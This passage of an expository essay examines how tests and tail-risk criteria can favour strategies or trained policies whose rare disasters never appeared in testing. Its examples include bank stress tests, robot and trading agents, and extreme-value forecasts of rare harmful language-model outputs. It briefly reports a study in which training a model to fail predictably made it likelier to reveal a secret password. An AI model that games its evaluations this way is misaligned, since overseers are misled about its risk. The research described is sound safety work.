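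For example, suppose there are two types of loan, and the second earns one percentage point more a year than the first. The published model projects a 10% loss on the first type and 6% on the second, but in a real crisis they would lose 10% and 20%. A bank that moves $20 billion from the first type to the second earns another $200 million a year and reduces its projected loss by $800 million, but its loss in a real crisis rises by $2 billion. The extra interest is a tail premium, and collecting it improves the bank's test result.

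Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes in the models and makes it easier for banks to plan their capital. A secret test can treat a bank unfairly without anyone being able to show it. But Barr worries that banks will object mainly to errors that raise their capital requirements, so public comment could gradually weaken the test. He calculated that the proposed changes to three sets of models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to its income model to offset much of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last because the new model relies on banks' own estimates.

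The 2026 test does not settle the dispute. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios very similar to those it had published in October. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the largest banks' total capital fell less in the test than in any since a 2020 reform. The banks may have been stronger, or the test may have been easier. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, had already objected that changes to the models reduced the test's severity. Gaming is a less likely explanation for that year, because the Fed had frozen the buffers until 2027, so banks had little to gain from a better result.

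On September 30, the Fed's board adopted the stress test reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. Averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their overall level (Bao, 2026, in Chinese, on the news site Wallstreetcn). Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks, and only the larger loss will count. This makes it harder to pass by hedging against a single shock, but banks can still prepare for both if they know them in advance.

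Christopher Appel, a former Fed official quoted by Bao, wants supervisors to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less from optimizing for a particular scenario, but supervisors would need another way to set the requirements.

### What a pass leaves open

A search guided by weaker agents can miss failures that only the final agent has. Xu, Wang and colleagues took 10,658 starting positions from the humanoid's training records and reran them with the final agent. The outcome changed in 845 cases, and in 406 of those the final agent fell where an earlier one had succeeded. For the self-driving car, 291 successes became failures and 227 failures became successes. The failure predictors were still useful, but some of their training examples were out of date.

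*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects the predictor with results from the agent under test, although a poor initial predictor can slow the correction. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over all possible conditions if the most difficult tasks reveal no failures. This protects against a misleading predictor but gives up much of the gain in speed.

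The tests may also leave out the cause of a disaster. Warner and colleagues varied only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, so their search could not find a collision with another cause, such as a failed brake. The Fed's test does not include the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble at once, which is why Barr wants its other assumptions to be conservative. Other investors had copied LTCM's trades, which made its losses much worse in 1998. A test of one fund's positions would miss that danger unless the tester also considered who else held them.

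Even a very thorough test can only put an upper limit on the failure rate in the conditions it covers. Suppose 30,000 episodes without a failure show that a policy fails at most once in 10,000 episodes in conditions that make up 99% of normal use. If the tester knows nothing about the remaining 1%, the policy might fail there every time. Its overall failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, a hundred times the limit for the conditions tested.

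Choosing the winner by its test results also brings back the optimizer's curse. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of organizing a language-model agent's work on 80 customer-service tasks. On the 40 tasks they used for selection, the best method succeeded 3.75 percentage points more often than the basic one. The two did equally well on the other 40, though 40 tasks are too few to rule out a modest real difference. They also looked for types of task on which the winner lost its advantage, but the types they found were not stable when they resampled the data.

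Repeating the same kind of stress test does not help against strategies whose weakness it cannot detect. In the earlier pool of 1,000 strategies, suppose investors add a stress test that all 900 safe strategies pass and that catches 90 of the 100 ruin-prone ones. After the first selection, the ruin-prone share is only about 8%, compared with 48% without the test. But the test misses all the ruin-prone strategies that remain. If investors copy the winners and repeat the process with the same test, the share rises to about 43% after the second round and 86% after the third. A test that catches nine out of ten ruin-prone strategies delays the rise in their share by only about one round, even if nobody tries to game it. To keep the share low, investors would have to keep adding tests that detect different weaknesses.

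## Which tail-sensitive criteria help to choose among trained policies?

Rare disasters barely change the mean, so several other criteria for ranking tested policies give more weight to the worst results. These criteria can help once failures appear, but they cannot detect a hidden ruin tail. Most of them still rank a ruin-prone policy first if it has not failed yet.

### Three policies and seven scores

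Suppose a developer trains three trading policies, called Cautious, Volatile and Fragile, and tests each in 20 simulated episodes that last one year each. The table lists their yearly returns from worst to best.

| Number of years | Cautious | Volatile | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −13% | 4% |
| 1 | 3% | −3% | 6% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| 8 | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| 4 | 6% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 | 7% | 17% | 10% |
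| 1 | 9% | 27% | 12% |

Cautious and Volatile would produce the same proportions in a longer test. Fragile also has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, but an 82% chance of avoiding this for 20 years.

The developer can score the *n* returns in several ways besides the mean:

- The *worst observed episode* is the lowest of the *n* returns.
- A *low quantile* is the return that marks off the worst fraction *α* of results. With *α* = 10% and 20 results, it is the second-worst result. Value at risk is the same figure expressed as a loss.
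- *CVaR* is the average of the worst fraction *α* of results, here the two worst. If *αn* is not a whole number, the usual estimate is the highest value, over all *x*, of *x* − Σ max(*x* − *R*ᵢ, 0)/(*αn*), where *R*ᵢ is the return in episode *i*.
- A *lower confidence bound* is the mean minus a multiple of the spread. The table below subtracts twice the spread, measured either by the standard deviation or by the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of the results from their own median.
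- The *mean logarithm of wealth* is the average of ln(1 + *R*ᵢ), which gives the long-run growth rate. A single total loss makes it minus infinity, as it does the manipulation-proof measure.

| Criterion | Cautious | Volatile | Fragile, clean record | Fragile, one total loss in 20 | Fragile, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Worst episode | 1% | −13% | 4% | −100% | −100% |
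| 10% quantile | 3% | −3% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2% | −8% | 5% | −48% | −5.6% |
| Mean − 2 × MAD | 3% | −3% | 6% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean − 2 × standard deviation | 1.9% | −8.5% | 4.9% | −44.6% | −14.8% |
| Mean logarithm | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.077 | −∞ | −∞ |

Fragile ranks first on every criterion when its record contains no sign of ruin. If no candidate has failed, a tail criterion can only penalize ordinary variation, so five of the seven criteria rank Volatile last, although it never loses more than 13% in a year.

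A single total loss in Fragile's record corrects most of the rankings, but not the one by the 10% quantile. The quantile depends only on the second-worst result, so Fragile still ranks first. Even unlimited data would not help, because ruin occurs in only 1% of years and the quantile marks off the worst 10%. The bound based on the MAD also favours Fragile in the long run.

CVaR has a milder form of this weakness. With unlimited data, the worst 10% of Fragile's years are one-tenth total losses and nine-tenths ordinary years, so its CVaR is −5.6%, better than Volatile's −8%. Fragile would rank last only if the developer averaged less than about the worst 7% of results.

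### How many episodes CVaR needs

Averaging a smaller fraction of the results makes CVaR more sensitive to ruin, but it also leaves fewer results to average. The table is for normally distributed returns. Its third column gives the number of episodes needed for a standard error of one tenth of the returns' standard deviation. Estimating the mean this precisely takes 100 episodes.

| Fraction averaged | Results used, out of 1,000 | Episodes for that precision | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing an event this rare |
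|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 370 | 29 |
| 1% | 10 | 2,100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 14,400 | 2,995 |

Returns with heavier tails require more episodes. Observing one failure is also not enough for a good estimate. Fragile's true CVaR for the worst 1% of years is −100%, but if 300 episodes include only one total loss, the worst 1% consists of that loss and two ordinary years, which gives an estimate of about −31%.

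*Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (Ahn and Kim, 2025) studies how to choose the least risky of several options with a limited number of tests. The usual estimates of quantiles and CVaR become unreliable when the tail fraction of interest is too small for the number of tests. Ahn and Kim instead compare the options' *tail index*, which measures how slowly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. They prove that for sufficiently extreme losses, the option with the lowest tail index is the safest by both quantile and CVaR.

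This makes better use of moderately large losses, but it assumes that losses follow a power law in the far tail. Neither Strategy B nor Fragile fits that assumption. Ahn and Kim suggest first discarding options with an unacceptable average loss, then comparing the tails of the rest, so that the safest option isn't also a very poor one.

Training a policy to maximize CVaR suffers from the same shortage of data. The standard method uses only the worst fraction of runs, so if that fraction is 1%, it discards the other 99%. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the runs but limits how much a good one can count. With the right limit, this leads to the same best policy and uses the data more efficiently. It still cannot learn from a disaster that never occurs in training.

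### The winner's curse in CVaR

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated CVaR favours policies whose bad episodes happened not to occur in the test. Suppose 50 policies are equally good and have bell-shaped returns with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 1,000 episodes each, the highest observed mean exceeds the true mean by about 0.36 points on average. The highest estimated CVaR is too high by about 0.7 points for the worst 10% of episodes and about 1.6 points for the worst 1%.

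Hidden ruin makes the error far larger. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies for 200 episodes each, and all of them have Fragile's returns and its 1% risk of ruin. Each policy has a 13% chance of getting through its test without ruin, so there is a 94% chance that at least one will. Such a policy will rank first, with an estimated CVaR of about 4% for the worst 1% of years, when the true figure is −100%.

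Testing the winner for another 200 episodes would reveal at least one total loss 87% of the time. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same safeguard by keeping test outcomes out of the optimization when it learns policies from data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate estimate or the best choice.

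The problem is worse for investors who optimize a whole portfolio, because every possible mix of assets is a candidate. *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) analyses portfolios chosen for the best CVaR, which finance also calls expected shortfall. If one asset happens to beat another in every period of the sample, a bet on the first against the second appears to make money even in its worst periods, so optimizing CVaR means making the bet as large as possible. With two equally good assets and five months of data, this happens by luck one time in 16.

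Caccioli and his co-authors conclude that optimizing Expected Shortfall is illusory for realistic portfolios, even if returns follow a bell curve. *Contour map of estimation error for Expected Shortfall* (2015) finds that the number of observations must exceed the number of assets by "several factors of ten". For 100 assets, that means at least several thousand monthly returns, or centuries of data.

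### Choosing checkpoints by their worst episode

*For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TD7, a training algorithm that picks checkpoints by their minimum return to reduce the effect of instability during training. With an earlier algorithm, TD3, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten evaluations would be 50% worse than the current one.

TD7 pauses training and runs the current policy for up to 20 episodes. If every episode scores higher than the saved checkpoint's worst episode, the current policy replaces the checkpoint. If any episode scores lower, the test stops and training resumes, which limits the time spent on poor policies. For the first 750,000 steps, TD7 uses one episode per test because long tests slow early learning.

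Fujimoto and colleagues say that averaging many episodes would be ideal, but the minimum penalizes unstable policies when only a few episodes can be run. They compared the two rules on five simulated robots, with ten seeds each. The table gives average returns after 5 million steps, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Minimum of up to 20 episodes | Mean of 20 episodes | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
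| HalfCheetah | 18,165 ± 255 | 18,137 ± 417 | 18,328 ± 331 |
| Hopper | 4,075 ± 225 | 4,061 ± 160 | 3,851 ± 372 |
| Walker2d | 7,397 ± 454 | 7,347 ± 459 | 6,519 ± 209 |
| Ant | 10,133 ± 966 | 9,866 ± 804 | 10,388 ± 1,024 |
| Humanoid | 10,281 ± 588 | 9,850 ± 497 | 9,521 ± 820 |

The minimum rule did slightly better than the mean rule on every task, but all the differences are within the margin of error. A version of the mean rule that could also stop early did better than the minimum rule on Hopper and Humanoid. These results suggest that the minimum rule reduces average return little, if at all. They don't show that the chosen policies fail less often, because Fujimoto and colleagues judged them only by average return.

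The rule should help catch fairly common failures. A policy that fails in one episode out of 20 has a 64% chance of failing during a 20-episode test, and one serious failure is enough to reject it. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes, the chance is only 2%. The minimum is also a noisier score than the mean. For bell-shaped returns, it varies more than twice as much from one 20-episode test to the next.

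### Trading performance for reproducibility

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose ranking policies by a lower confidence bound. They let the developer decide how much average return to give up for *reproducibility*, their term for the consistency of a policy's results. In their example, one robot cooks the best breakfast ever made on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the other 15%, while another always cooks a breakfast slightly worse than the first robot's best. Both have the same average score, but most people would probably prefer the second.

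Flageat and colleagues recommend the MAD as the measure of spread because outliers hardly affect it, but that is a disadvantage if the outliers are the failures. Suppose the first robot scores 100 for a perfect breakfast and zero for burnt eggs, while the second always scores 85. Most of the first robot's results are exactly 100, so its median is 100 and its MAD is zero. The second robot's MAD is also zero, and the two tie however heavily the MAD is weighted. The standard deviation, which Flageat and colleagues offer as an alternative, is 36 points for the first robot and zero for the second.

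They also compared policies from several training methods, running each policy 256 times. In the Ant task with random starting positions, policies from SAC, a common method, had a mean return of 7,269 and a MAD of 1.70. Policies from a method that also rewarded consistency had a mean of 5,156 and a MAD of 0.11. Choosing the more consistent policies gives up 29% of the mean return, which makes sense only if reducing MAD by one point is worth at least about 1,300 points of return. When the robot's movements had random errors, SAC's MAD rose to 119, and the more consistent policies ranked higher if a one-point reduction was worth more than about 17 points of return.

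Consistent results do not always indicate safety. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) trains agents with different attitudes to risk to walk past a cliff in a simple grid. The cautious agent stays farthest from the edge, while the risk-seeking one walks right beside it. Yet the risk-seeking agent's route is 15 steps long with no measurable variation, so a criterion based on the spread of route lengths would give it a perfect score.

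### Choosing policies from logged data

Sometimes it is too risky or expensive to test every new policy. Developers then estimate each policy's mean return from records of the one already in use, and try only the *k* most promising on real users. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a score for comparing the methods that make these estimates. They call it SharpeRatio@k:

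(best@*k* − *J*)/std@*k*.

Here best@*k* is the highest true mean return among the *k* chosen policies, *J* is the mean return of the current policy, and std@*k* is the standard deviation of the chosen policies' true means. Suppose the current policy has a mean return of 5. One method chooses three policies with true means of 10, 9 and 8, and another chooses three with 10, 6 and 2. Both find the same best policy, but the first method scores 6.1 and the second scores 1.5, because trying a policy with a mean return of 2 would harm users.

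The choice between SharpeRatio@5 and a standard measure of selection error changed which method ranked best in 59 of 70 runs, with ten runs on each of seven simulated tasks.

SharpeRatio@k measures the risk of including a policy that is bad on average, not the risk that a policy with a good average will occasionally fail disastrously. If three chosen policies all had Fragile's 1% chance of ruin and the same mean, the denominator would be zero and the score infinite.

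### Extrapolating from milder results

*Extreme-value theory* estimates the probability of losses larger than any in the record. It relies on a mathematical result about the tails of distributions. For most standard distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(loss > *u* + *y*, given loss > *u*) ≈ (1 + *ξy*/*s*)^(−1/*ξ*).

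The scale *s* and shape *ξ* are estimated from the losses above the threshold. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*s*), and large losses quickly become very rare. This method is called peaks over threshold. *TailBooster* (2026) describes it and an alternative, block maxima, which uses only the largest value in each block, such as each year's worst daily loss.

The shape parameter *ξ* strongly affects how often extreme losses occur. Suppose 1% of a policy's episodes lose more than 20 points, and these losses exceed 20 by an average of 5 points. With that average fixed, a loss of more than 50 points should occur about once in 40,000 episodes if *ξ* is zero, and about once in 4,900 if *ξ* is 0.5.

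Researchers can check an extrapolation by setting aside the most extreme results and trying to predict them from milder ones. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) does this one result at a time, with a betting test like those used for fund managers. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the losses that matter most are larger than any available for the check. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) warns that this difficulty makes it harder to compare and select models fairly.

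*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) compares extreme-value estimates with ordinary CVaR for training policies that hedge financial risks. Both methods focused on the worst 0.1% of 50,000 to 400,000 simulated paths, or 50 to 400 paths. The policies did about equally well under normal conditions, but those trained with extreme-value estimates had smaller errors in tests with heavier tails.

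### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory to predict failures that do not occur in testing. Their method works even if every test answer is harmless, because it uses the probability of a harmful answer:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer.
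2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Let *p* be the worst prompt's chance. If −ln *p* follows a straight line on a log-log plot against the number of prompts, each tenfold increase in prompts reduces it by a third. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have about a 0.2% chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

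Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

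They also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write test prompts. One model was cheaper and the other wrote better prompts, and the task was to predict which would find the more dangerous prompt for the same cost. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer, and 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100. This is moderate evidence that forecasts can rank tails, but it doesn't test whether they help to choose which model to release.

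Measuring the tail can change a ranking of models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models and sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully.

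The ranking may also depend on the prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long answers and how often ten of them produce extremely repetitive ones. They suggest using such estimates to compare candidate models. The estimated probabilities varied substantially between models and between sets of artificially generated prompts, and they caution that these probabilities don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

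### When extrapolation fails

Extrapolation assumes that milder results come from the same process as the disaster. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how Jones and colleagues' method fails when a rare kind of input causes the worst outcomes. In one of their experiments, an agent must cross a grid to reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none with traps, in which case its results contain no information about how the agent handles them. A deployment of 1,920 layouts will almost always include at least one.

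The failure also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used chatbot users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst results follow the forecast more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 14 and 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. But a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When they removed a safeguard against this and kept the same test prompts throughout training, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 11%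 to more than 50%.

Extrapolation is least useful when ruin has a separate cause that leaves no trace in milder results. Fragile's worst ordinary year is a gain of 4%, so extrapolating from its ordinary years would make even a small loss look almost impossible. More years without ruin would make this wrong forecast look more certain. Similarly, a robot's stumbles can help predict its falls, but not a power failure caused by a loose battery connection.

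Extrapolating from the cause of the losses can work better than extrapolating from the losses themselves. A fund that sells puts may have steady returns for years, but share prices regularly fall by 3% or 5% during that time. An investor who has stress-tested the fund's positions to find how large a fall would ruin it can use extreme-value theory to estimate how often falls that large happen. This still relies on markets behaving as they did in the past, but the data contain falls of different sizes to extrapolate from.

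### What caution costs

A tail criterion can lead a developer to reject a good policy. If the developer discovers Fragile's flaw and discards that policy, Cautious scores better than Volatile on every criterion in the earlier comparison except the mean and the mean logarithm. Yet $100 invested for the 20 test years grows to $367 with Volatile and $265 with Cautious. Volatile is the better choice for someone who reinvests everything over a long period and can tolerate losing 13% in a year.

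With enough data, the mean logarithm ranks Volatile first, Cautious second and Fragile last, as such an investor would want. But it gives minus infinity to any policy that can lose everything, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. Few real policies have exactly zero chance of losing everything, so the developer still has to decide what risk is acceptable. The logarithm also suits only results that compound, and a robot's scores do not compound.

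Limiting tail risk doesn't always lower average return. *BCPPO* (2026) compares a training method that limits tail risk with other methods on five simulated tasks. In 13 of 30 comparisons, that method was at least as good on both return and CVaR and better on at least one. In the other 17, one method had the higher return and the other had the better CVaR. Of 175 trained policies, 18 stayed within the safety budget on average but exceeded it in their worst episodes, so checking only the average would have missed them.

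The developer also has to choose how much weight to give the tail, and past results are an unreliable guide. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) trains trading policies with different weights on the mean and on CVaR. The weighting with the best CVaR in the training period was not the best in the later test period. Trying many weightings and keeping the one with the best record would therefore again select on past performance.
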